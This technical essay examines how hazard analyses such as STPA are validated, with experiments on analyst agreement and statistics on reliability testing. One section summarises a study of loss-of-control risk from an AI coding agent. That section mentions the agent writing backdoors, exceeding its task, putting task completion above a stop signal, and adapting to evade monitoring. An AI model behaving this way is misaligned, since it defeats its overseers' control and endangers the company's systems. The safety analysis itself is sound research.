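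The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the obvious hazards, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. A shared system model makes this much worse. If both teams start from a control structure that omits the speed controller, they will both miss every hazard involving the throttle. Their lists will still overlap heavily, so the estimated number of missed hazards will be low. A second team therefore tests the system model only if it builds its own.

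Simulation tests a model's dynamic behavior, especially how the controlled process responds and how long everything takes. Engineers can run the braking model and a more detailed one (or a real car on a track) through the same braking scenario and compare the stopping distances. The 0.3-second delay would show up on the first run. But a simulator is also a model, and if its programmers also assumed a dry road, both models will give the same wrong answer. Human behavior is harder to simulate than braking. Researchers who compared a model of overtaking with real drivers in a driving simulator found that its predictions had limited validity and that it would have to be adapted for changed conditions. They thought their procedure was better suited to calibrating such a model than to validating it.

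Analysts write down what the model assumes, and engineers measure whether it is true. For example, engineers can easily test "the car slows by 8 metres per second every second" on a dry road, on a wet road and with worn tyres, and the wet test would have exposed the error in the safe speed. According to Rae and colleagues, the assumptions that somebody will detect a problem and that a safeguard will work often turn out to be false. Engineers don't test assumptions that nobody wrote down. The analysts who forgot grip did write down a deceleration, so a good tester may discover that grip matters by asking when that number changes. But no written assumption would lead the tester to a controller that the analysts left out of the drawing.

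### Benchmark exercises and their spread of answers

In a benchmark exercise, the organisers give many teams the same plant to assess, then compare their answers. In 1992, Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results of a European exercise on chemical risk. Rae and colleagues summarise it together with two similar exercises, reported by Markert and by Fabbri. The teams had the same source data but chose their own methods to estimate the likelihood of the same event, such as a gas release that kills civilians. Their estimates commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in the extreme case by a factor of a million.

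Companies often need far more precision than that. Rae and colleagues describe an aircraft system that may show a dangerous fault at most once in a million flight hours. The analysts estimate 0.8 faults in that time, so the system is acceptable only if their estimate is too low by no more than 0.2. Rae and colleagues conclude that the claim of real-world accuracy is false, because a method can't be accurate if different people get very different answers from it. They found no study that contradicts the benchmark results. Agreement between the teams wouldn't have proved the method accurate, since they could all have made the same mistake.

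A completeness claim contains no probability, so the benchmark results don't refute it directly. But to estimate how often gas kills people, teams must first decide which releases can occur and how the gas can reach a town, and some of the spread in their estimates probably comes from those decisions. We can't tell from the exercises how much, because the teams also used different methods.

Rae and colleagues still see some value in the assessments, because engineers may learn something about safety from each of several quite different models of the same plant. Paying for several could even be a cheap way to learn. This is a good defence of hazard analysis as a source of ideas, but it doesn't support a claim that any one of those models is complete.

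### How often people validate their models

In *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2021), Sadeghi and Goerlandt examined how researchers validate the models they publish. They searched the journal *Safety Science* for articles from 2010 to 2019 that concern a model, method, approach or framework as well as safety, risk, reliability or resilience. The sample has 151 articles, including 8 from 2010 and 30 from 2019. For each article they recorded, among other things, the industry, model type, stage of the system's life and approach to validation.

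Sadeghi and Goerlandt found no link between validation and industry, model type, life-cycle stage, country or safety concept, though one might expect more validation in the industries with the worst accidents, or for systems already in operation, where data exist. The p-values for these five tests lie between 0.50 and 0.60, so if there were no real link, chance alone would produce patterns at least as strong in at least half of all samples. With 151 articles divided among many categories, the tests could easily miss a moderate difference, but there is no sign that one part of the field has solved the problem for the others. Sadeghi and Goerlandt also list three things validation can do, of which only the first is possible without finding something wrong: establish confidence in a model, identify more hazards, and bring the model's output closer to empirical data.

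Sadeghi's 2023 thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, includes a study of practitioners. Sadeghi concludes that validation is not common among researchers, and that practitioners find it hard because they lack clear guidance. The thesis proposes a validation framework for STPA with 15 tests, meant to assess how comprehensive, accurate and credible an analysis is. The STPA experts Sadeghi interviewed liked having guidance for each step and found some of the more theoretical tests worth considering. The framework provides guidance that was missing, but interviews can't show whether an analysis that passes the 15 tests misses fewer hazards than one that fails them. Sadeghi calls for further testing of the framework's practical usefulness.

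These complaints date back to at least 1988, when *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* observed that critics often called safety analyses incomplete and inaccurate but had no sound basis for saying so, because hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically. It proposed evaluating them by their reliability, validity and coverage. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed theories of validity, frameworks for validating a particular analysis and the evidence that such analyses are valid. They noted that several industries use quantitative risk analysis for design and licensing, but that academic research on its validity is much scarcer. A 2024 review of 149 studies on early verification and validation in model-based systems engineering, where engineers design from formal diagrams instead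 of documents, also found very little real-world application or validation of the proposed solutions.

### Experiments on analysts

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have tested hazard analysts with a scoring scheme called signal detection theory. Each candidate item falls into one of four groups. It is a hit (*H*) if both the participant and a reference list include it, a miss (*M*) if only the reference list does, a false alarm (*FA*) if only the participant does, and a correct rejection (*CR*) if neither does. The hit rate is *H*/(*H* + *M*) and the false alarm rate is *FA*/(*FA* + *CR*). The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four numbers:

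MCC = (*H* × *CR* − *FA* × *M*) / √((*H* + *FA*)(*H* + *M*)(*CR* + *FA*)(*CR* + *M*))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. Suppose an expert lists 20 of 100 candidate risks for the emergency brake. An analyst also lists 20, of which 12 match the expert's. That makes 12 hits, 8 misses, 8 false alarms and 72 correct rejections, so the hit rate is 0.6, the false alarm rate is 0.1 and the MCC is 800/1600, or 0.5. In the research described next, 0.2 counts as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

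A group around Adam Hulme and Paul Salmon has done most of this work. They compared STPA with two other risk assessment methods, Net-HARMS and one that looks for broken links between the people and tasks in a system. Participants used the methods on two occasions, and the researchers measured how stable the results were and how well they matched a reference list. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA finds more than older methods do, but this experiment suggests that a longer list does not necessarily match the reference list better. In *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) also found weak to moderate scores for Net-HARMS when they compared participants' results with what they call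 a gold standard.

The most detailed results concern CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the sister method of STPA for analysing accidents, which uses the same kind of control structure. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared CAST with two other accident analysis methods and with expert analyses, and the correlations were again weak to moderate. A follow-up, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), examined whether analysts agree with each other and with their own earlier analyses. At each of two workshops four weeks apart, thirty professionals, mostly with postgraduate degrees, analysed the March 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The researchers gave each participant a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms and a list of 17 contributory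 factors, so the participants only had to assign each factor to a mechanism and choose a category for the failure.

| Agreement with CAST | Same person, four weeks apart (30 people) | Different people (10 people, 90 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate for assigning factors | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Hit rate for choosing the category | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Overall MCC | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The left column gives means and the right column gives medians. The researchers wanted a hit rate above 0.8. Only 14 of the 90 comparisons between different people reached that level for assigning factors, and only 3 did for choosing the category. CAST still did better than the other two methods, whose overall scores between different people were 0.31 and 0.34. The researchers suspect that the control structure helped by giving everyone the same picture of the system.

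Participants in this experiment did not have to build a system model or find any causes. The researchers say that reliability would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures. Practising analysts have to do both, and errors of model validity arise in that work. On the other hand, only two of the thirty participants described themselves as having medium or high expertise in the method, and each analysis lasted an hour. A team of specialists with several months might agree much more closely, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

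*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reviews earlier studies that give some idea of what happens when analysts have less help. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Analysts using the control-structure method agreed on 65 per cent of the causal factors, and those using AcciMap, which arranges causes on levels from government down to equipment, agreed on 38 per cent. The researchers measured validity by the overlap between the two methods, which was as low as 8 per cent. In a hospital study by Igene, Johnson and Long, three teams drew AcciMaps and found 15, 31 and 21 causal links.

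McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) report a better result for STPA in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. They compared four methods on an imaginary workplace, and STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest MCC. But only one analyst applied each method, and people vary so much even when they use the same method that the STPA analyst may just have been the best of the four.

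### Pooling, and the trouble with the answer key

Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that pooling several people's analyses is a partial remedy. They asked two groups to apply Net-HARMS and compared the results with an expert analysis. Individual participants did poorly in both groups, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. Dallat's doctoral thesis, *More than People, Equipment and Environment* (2018), tested the method with outdoor activity leaders and human factors researchers, and also concludes that finding the most credible risks takes several analysts.

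*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms along with hits. Suppose five analysts like the one in the braking example each have a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five miss a given risk is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one raises a given false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Real analysts' mistakes aren't independent, because they have read the same books and often share a system model. If that model has no variable for grip, each analyst's chance of finding the wet-road collision is close to zero, so five analysts do no better than one.

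Some false alarms may be useful to a safety engineer. Dallat and colleagues asked subject-matter experts to review the false alarms in their study, and the experts thought these may be credible risks. The expert analysis used as the answer key had therefore probably missed them. Dallat and Salmon, who helped develop the method, wrote that analysis, and subject-matter experts reviewed it.

The score measures how well the analyst reproduces the expert's list, so it can be too low or too high if the expert overlooks hazards. If 4 of the 8 false alarms in the braking example are real hazards that the expert overlooked, the analyst has 16 hits and 4 false alarms, and the MCC rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The low scores in these experiments may therefore be partly due to experts' omissions. But if the analyst overlooks the same hazard as the expert, the scheme counts it as a correct rejection, so some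 of the 72 correct rejections in the example may be real hazards.

An experimenter could get a better answer key by building a system with known faults and hiding its full description from the participants, or by waiting to see which accidents happen. The first method gives a true list only of the faults the experimenter put in, and the second takes decades. Until somebody does one or the other on a large scale, the experiments support only the conclusion that one analyst's list from STPA or a similar method is a poor guide to what another competent analyst would find. This undermines a completeness claim that rests on a single analysis.

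### Checks that can't fail

Poor agreement would matter less if companies treated hazard analyses as rough drafts. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe how safety work can provide unwarranted assurance. An activity suffers from what they call *probative blindness* if it raises people's confidence in a system but could not have revealed a problem if there had been one.

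Probability theory shows how much confidence a check deserves. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the braking model leaves out something important. She commissions a review that would find such an omission half the time and never raises a false objection. If the review finds nothing, the chance of an omission falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent. If the reviewer only checks that every cell of the table is full, which would expose an omission 5 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 19 per cent. The second review may cost as much and produce as long a report, but if the manager finds it as reassuring as the first, she is probatively blind, meaning that her confidence exceeds what the review supports.

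Every method in the catalogue can degenerate in this way. Engineers can test the deceleration only on a dry track in June, or give the second team the first team's control structure. They can also ask the wrong question about a method. A University of Queensland project, *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, compared four hazard identification methods, including STPA, and asked which was the most effective and the most acceptable to users. Both criteria are sensible, but users may well accept a method because it makes them feel they have covered everything. Rae and colleagues list one sign that reviewers can look for, which is a calculated risk that exactly meets a target someone else set. More generally, the team can write down before each check which result would make them change the model. If nobody can name one, the check has no value as evidence, though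 it may be useful for other purposes.

### Methods that need somebody to explain the controller

Several of these methods rely on someone who can say what the controller takes into account and how it decides. Nobody can do that for the trained brake, which weakens these methods to different degrees.

| Method | What somebody must be able to say about the controller | What the method can still check if the controller is trained |
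|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Its process model and decision rule | Hazards, channels and the table of unsafe control actions |
| Walkthrough with operators | Why it acts as it does | What operators have seen it do |
| Comparison with incident records | Nothing | Past unsafe actions, perhaps those of an older network |
| Second team or benchmark exercise | Enough to explain its unsafe actions | Everything before the loss scenarios |
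| Simulation | Nothing, if the controller itself runs in the simulator | Its behaviour in the simulated situations |
| Tests of stated assumptions | Which variables and rule the model assigns to it | Brakes, sensors and road, and the controller's responses |

Expert review loses the most value when the controller is a trained network. If the analysts write that the network recognises wet roads and brakes earlier on them, a reviewer will find this claim plausible because a sensible engineer would have programmed it that way. The reviewer would find the claim just as plausible if the network actually responded to darkness, so their approval is a case of probative blindness.

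A second team doesn't help much with this part of the analysis. Both teams will probably explain why the network might brake late by listing reasons a person or a program would brake late. A large overlap between their lists would mainly measure how similarly engineers think, and pooling the lists would probably add few other kinds of reasons.

Simulation is the method least weakened when the controller is a trained network, and in one respect it works better than with a human driver. To simulate a human driver, engineers first have to build a model of the driver, which may be inaccurate. They can run a trained network directly in the simulator, with the same weights it will have in the car, so they don't need to model how it works. They still have to model the road, the cameras and the other traffic well enough for the results to apply to real driving.

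Analysts need to reword assumptions about the controller so that engineers can test them without knowing the rule it follows. For example, analysts can replace "The controller stores the distance to the object" with "The controller brakes earlier on a wet road than on a dry one at the same distance and speed". But the test separates the effect of a wet road from the effect of darkness only if somebody thinks to vary the road surface and the light independently.

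## Case studies of hazard analysis with a trained controller

Analysts who apply STPA to a trained controller have to write something where the control algorithm and the process model would normally go. Most published case studies show the network as a single box in the control structure. One team added the training process to the diagram, and another largely gave up modelling the controller and flew it in a simulator instead.

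In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) show that analysts who know the process model can identify which part of it an engineer should check. They study systems that change their own settings while running, such as an underwater vehicle that chooses its speed and sensor settings. The vehicle's software keeps models of the vehicle, its surroundings and its goals in a shared store, which Diemert and Weber draw as a process model in the control structure. In one loss scenario, a sensor slows down, the stored model of how accuracy depends on speed is wrong, and the software picks a speed at which the vehicle records bad measurements.

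The analysis of this vehicle identified 45 unsafe control actions and 60 loss scenarios. It includes only one or two scenarios per action because the possible scenarios are "combinatorially many", so even with a known process model the list is a sample.

### The network as a single box

Qi and colleagues surveyed how people had used STPA on systems with machine learning up to 2023. Their search found 144 papers, and they kept the 31 that combined the two subjects. Self-driving vehicles were the most common application. In 17 of the 31 papers, the analysts had modified STPA or combined it with another method, for example to cover security or privacy. But the smallest unit in every control structure was still a whole component, so a trained network would appear as a single box with inputs and outputs. Only two papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.

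Drawing the controller as a box is enough to list its unsafe control actions but not to explain them, as a medical example shows. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, including a controller for an artificial pancreas that doses insulin without a person approving each dose. Its developers train the controller by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward. The lead author met every month for eight months with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom had worked on algorithms for insulin dosing.

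In the control diagram, the network and the insulin pump are both controllers. Rismani and colleagues also suggest describing the network's process model as a map of the environment and its control algorithm as a reward model. Both descriptions are doubtful. Some networks trained with a reward have no separate map and choose an action directly from sensor readings. The reward is used to score doses during training, but afterwards the weights determine the dose. A network can also earn a high reward by following a rule that nobody intended. If an analyst lists the reward as the control algorithm, the analysis records what the engineers wanted and leaves out how the network chooses a dose.

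Rismani and colleagues consulted developers and users, who said they could see little of what trained models had learned. Partly for this reason, the researchers drew the system boundaries around the development and use of a model instead of around the model alone. They say that their loss scenarios are not exhaustive and that the analysts' own values and assumptions affect the result. They recommend that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, compare their lists.

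### A coding agent inside an AI developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) imagine a generic AI company that lets a language model write and run programs to work on the company's own software. They base the company on public documents, including safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation, and analyse it with three methods. The main loss they consider is people losing control over the company's infrastructure or code.

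**Published governance.** In System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts check a written plan of how an organisation will operate. They look for control loops with missing parts, such as an action that nobody is assigned to take. AI companies don't publish such a plan, so the team wrote one from the public sources. It contains 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and the team found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it.

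Four of the control actions have no named controller: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the agent, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law already requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer may approve a temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but that no named counterpart may cut deployment back. The gap is only partial, because the same officer may restrict deployment in general decisions about scaling, according to their table.

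The claim is that the public record does not mention these roles, though they may exist inside real companies. The 50 gaps therefore measure how complete an outsider's model can be. A company might close several of them by naming the person responsible.

The coding agent is not among the 15 controllers in this analysis. It appears as a controlled process in three settings: ordinary coding, long autonomous runs, and research in which several agents share their findings. But five of the controllers are AI systems that monitor or review the agent's work, so they raise the same problem. For one of these five, the researchers say that a monitor that sees the agent's responses without the prompts has a narrower process model than one that sees both. Establishing this does not require inspecting the weights, because a network cannot keep track of information it never receives. However, a monitor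 that does receive the prompts may still ignore them.

For the STPA, the team drew a much simpler diagram of the control structure, with three controllers: a safety and security oversight function, a software engineer, and the coding agent. The engineer and the agent are also controlled processes, since others can give them commands. The company's codebase is at the bottom of the diagram. The agent has two control actions, writing code and executing shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Unsafe versions of these actions include writing code that contains "security vulnerabilities, backdoors, or other harmful content" and running commands that go beyond the task.

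The team had a language model generate about 250 candidate loss scenarios, which were then independently verified. A second instance of the model grouped them into general types, 35 of which appear in the published table. Ten of the types concern the controller's own reasoning, and most of these are based on knowledge of human behavior, such as over-trust, diffusion of responsibility, and getting used to warning signs that have so far proved harmless. Only one refers to a "learned policy", which prioritizes finishing the task over obeying a stop signal.

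The only type of explanation the table gives for an agent that writes vulnerable code is over-trust, in which the controller has become too confident in the process it controls and no longer checks it. This fits an engineer who approves the agent's work too quickly, but it is much less clear that it explains why a network would write a backdoor. Misnumbering may be part of the problem, since the table links the agent's failure to write any code to a type about code that becomes vulnerable when combined with other code. In effect, the analysis substitutes human psychology for the agent's unknown process model, and the study does not test whether human psychology fits the agent.

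**Ordinary variation.** The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), describes work as a set of linked activities. Analysts ask how normal variation in several activities could add up to an accident even if none of them fails. FRAM assumes that technical functions vary little, because engineers design them to be predictable. Carlucci and colleagues had to set this assumption aside because the agent's output varies as much as a person's, but the agent works at machine speed. They describe the agent by the range of its output, from correct code to code with security defects that look like reasonable design choices, rather than by a control algorithm. They did not measure how often each kind of output occurs.

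This analysis produced some of the study's most convincing results, because they do not depend on how the agent decides. For example, a human reviewer receives the agent's code with the agent's explanation, which shapes what the reviewer expects. The reviewer then tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over several months, the agent's work also accumulates in the tests and documentation that the company uses to judge later work, so any systematic bias the agent has may end up in the tests.

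These results rest on two further assumptions of FRAM. The first is that analysts observe how people actually work, but public documents describe how companies intend them to work. The second is that nobody deliberately works against the controls. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption.

They do not claim completeness. They call the results "exploratory rather than exhaustive" and warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios the analysts consider. They also say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. That is reasonable, but it weakens even a claim of relative completeness, because the analysis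 could at best be complete relative to one of several defensible models. Participants in the CAST experiments often disagreed even though they all received the same control structure.

### Adding the training process

Qi and colleagues demonstrate DeepSTPA, their variant of STPA, on an emergency brake whose controller is a deep Q-network. The network estimates the total future reward of each possible action in the current situation, and the controller normally chooses the action with the highest estimate. Their analysis starts from an existing STPA of an emergency brake, with the usual sensors, controller and actuators, and extends it in two directions.

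The control diagram also includes the development process around the car, in which developers design the reward and the simulated driving scenarios, then train, evaluate and install the network. This makes the developers controllers, so analysts can apply STPA to them as they would to any other controller. The listed unsafe control actions include designing an incomplete reward function and choosing the wrong hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts. A reward function would be incomplete, for example, if it gave points for avoiding the object ahead but did not account for a lorry close behind.

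This part of the extension works well because the developers' decisions leave records and analysts can interview the developers. They could ask the developers of the trained brake when the rainy recordings were made, and learn that most came from winter evenings. They would have no reason to ask this if the control structure showed only the car.

DeepSTPA also divides the network's box into its layers, with weaker results. In one entry, a layer that processes the image through a small moving window may miss details if the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. Another entry is a gap between the network's estimate of the best reward and the true value. Qi and colleagues list both as unsafe control actions, but by the rules in the *STPA Handbook* they belong among the loss scenarios, because they are possible causes of a wrong braking command rather than actions in a context.

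A gap between the estimated and true values of actions becomes dangerous when it changes which action the network ranks highest. Suppose the true value of braking is 10 and that of not braking is 4. A network that estimates 16 and 10 is off by 6 on each but still brakes. One that estimates 8 and 9 has a smaller total error but does not brake. An analyst would need to know where the errors change the order of the actions, which depends on the weights of the particular network.

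To explain the gap, Qi and colleagues suggest that the network generalises poorly, that it needs too many training samples, that rewards are too rare, or that training strikes the wrong balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones. Their remedies include more varied training data and a better-shaped reward. These explanations and remedies would apply equally to a deep Q-network that plays a video game. In place of the missing control algorithm, Qi and colleagues list known weaknesses of the whole family of algorithms, and their case study does not test which of these the brake's network has.

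The DeepSTPA paper makes a stronger claim about coverage than this supports. Its comparison table rates ordinary STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", while taking more time and effort. The paper is rating its own method, without an independent list of hazards to score against. It argues that a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe control actions and more scenarios, but that is almost true by construction and shows only that the list is longer. The paper also says that a more complete list of causal scenarios would require experts in deep reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with "comprehensively".

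### Trials in place of a control structure

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) keep the losses, the hazards and the four types of unsafe control action, but replace the control structure with the phases of a mission. They then look for loss scenarios by running the trained controller instead of analysing a diagram.

Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. A network trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million time steps controls the whole flight. The requirements limit the drone's speed to 15 metres per second and set a minimum distance of 0.25 metres from any obstacle. The team looked at successful flights and divided the mission into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

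The published results concern obstacle avoidance. The table of unsafe control actions treats "obstacle avoidance" as the control action, but this is a human description of a stretch of flight, not a command that the network sends. The unsafe versions are failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that is not there, and reacting too late or too weakly.

In each trial, the drone started a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point equally far behind it. The team repeated this at five wind speeds.

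| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The team reports 20 runs in still air and 20 in wind of 9 metres per second, and the other percentages are consistent with 20 runs per condition. Assuming 20 runs at each wind speed, one failed at 4.5 metres per second and nine failed at 9 metres per second. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, 90 per cent of runs succeeded.

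These trials showed roughly where the controller's performance collapses, which a table of unsafe control actions could not, and they needed no theory of how the network works. But Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from them that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, as long as the obstacles do not vary in size. One failure in 20 runs is an odd basis for calling a drone safe, and so few runs can show little about rare failures.

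The conclusion also conflicts with their list of hazards. The first hazard listed is the drone violating the minimum separation from obstacles, which happened even with a single tree and no wind, the mildest conditions they tested. They write that the violation did not lead to a loss scenario, since the drone completed all of these runs. But a drone that passes too close to a tree is in a hazardous state whether or not it hits the tree.

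In their loss scenarios, they attribute the failures at 9 metres per second mainly to avoidance that was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong, which describes what the drone did wrong but not why. They acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures, but that "true causal understanding of neural network decisions remains limited".

The paper states that the method "cannot guarantee identification of all possible loss scenarios", that even systematic trials may miss rare cases, and that the analysis assumes a faithful simulator. In principle, a team could still claim to have tried every combination on its list of disturbances. The method names eight kinds, including sensor noise, delayed actuators, fog and wind. Testing each kind at five levels would give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and running each combination 20 times would take about 7.8 million flights.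 The published trials cover five wind speeds and two arrangements of trees, and do not combine the tree cluster with wind.

The division into phases replaces one model with another. Because the team took the phases from successful flights, they could miss a type of failure that fits none of them. Each trial starts from a fixed position, whereas on a real mission the drone reaches the tree in whatever state the previous phase left it. The isolated test does not show what happens if the drone arrives fast and tilted after correcting for a gust.

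### What each strategy leaves unvalidated

Suppose a trained emergency brake acts too late for a van parked in the rain. A team that treats the network as a black box can list this unsafe action, but any cause it gives, such as the network misclassifying the wet road as dry, remains an untested guess. The lack of a tested explanation matters less if a simpler monitor can override the network. Engineers have applied STPA to that design too.

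A team that analyses the training process would notice, without examining the network, that nearly all the wet roads in the recordings are dark. This is a useful lead, but the team would still have to find out what the network learned, because the training records show only what it had a chance to learn.

A team that relies on trials could run the brake on wet and dry tracks by day and by night, which would separate the effect of water from that of darkness under the tested conditions. These trials would not show how the brake behaves on ice or at untested speeds. If the team used a simulator, they would also not show whether the simulated rain is close enough to real rain in the camera images. The team would get the idea of varying the light from the analysis of the recordings, since the method of running trials gives no reason to do so.

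The two approaches therefore work better together. The drone study partly combined them, because Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from the trials that the training had included too little wind. They added 3 million time steps of training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Repeating the trials with the retrained drone would have tested their explanation, but they left those results for a later publication.

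## What tests of a trained controller show about its behaviour

An engineer who knows a controller's rule can work out what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. Without the rule, engineers can test the controller instead. A record of a trained brake controller's response to every possible input would describe its control behaviour completely, even without the control algorithm, but there are far too many inputs to test. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible values, a number with about 24,000 digits.

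Engineers test a controller on a sample of inputs and use statistics to infer how it behaves on the rest. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call this treating software as a black box, because the tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without looking at the internal structure. The statistics are the same for a trained network as for a written program, but they give a failure rate, and a completeness claim is about something else.

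### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose the brake fails with probability *p* in each test run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A brake that fails 20 per cent of the time would get through 20 runs cleanly in about 1 per cent of attempts, so an engineer who sees 20 clean runs can fairly safely rule it out. A brake that fails 5 per cent of the time would manage it in 36 per cent of attempts, so she can't rule that out. The usual convention is to reject every *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest *p* left satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

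*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 clean runs this is 13.9 per cent. For large *n* it is very close to 3/*n*.

If some runs fail, the engineer sets the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*. With one failure in 20 runs, the equation is (1 − *p*)^20 + 20*p*(1 − *p*)^19 = 0.05, and the bound rises to 21.6 per cent.

| Runs | Bound with no failures | Bound with one failure |
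|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

By this measure, the 20 flights without a failure in still air that Senczyszyn and colleagues report for their drone are compatible with a failure rate of one flight in eight. The "95 per cent" describes the procedure, which sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty, and not the probability that this particular brake's failure rate is below the bound.

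An emergency brake needs two reliability calculations. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes the probability of failure on demand, which suits a safety system that acts only when something has gone wrong, from the rate of failures over time, which suits a system in constant control. Failing to brake for a parked van is a failure on demand, and 30,000 staged approaches without a collision would bound its probability at one in 10,000. Needless braking can happen at any moment, so it needs a rate. To show that it happens less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would need about 30,000 hours of driving without it, which is over a billion correct decisions in a row if the brake makes ten a second.

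The staged approaches can be run quickly in a simulator, where 30,000 runs of ten seconds each take 83 hours on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observed that fast computers had eased the shortage of tests. The doubt then concerns the equipment around the test, including the means of judging whether a run succeeded. The drone study, for example, counted flights that passed too close to a tree as successes.

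### Rates too low to test

Regulators often demand failure rates far below one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli consider a flight control system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, that allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A system that just meets the requirement fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They would need about three failures, or 342 years of testing, to reach a reasonably reliable verdict.

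Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a clean record predicts. If somebody starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, they calculate the chance of a further *t* clean hours as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. A much stronger conclusion requires strong grounds for confidence before testing. Engineers have some for the hand-written brake, because they have read the rule and checked it against the requirements, but they have little besides the tests for the trained brake.

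A company's experience with earlier products gives only limited evidence that its next one is safe. If it has trained eight brakes by the same method and all eight turned out safe, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method with *n* successes in *n* attempts, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth is safe too. That assumes the ninth resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

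Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Two networks that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on the same recordings of rainy winter evenings also have an obvious reason to fail together. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would require the kind of test that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

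According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but also notes that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit.

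### Miles without a death

Cars are the best-known case. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the zero-failure bound to calculate that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only bounding it, would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that the cars were this safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

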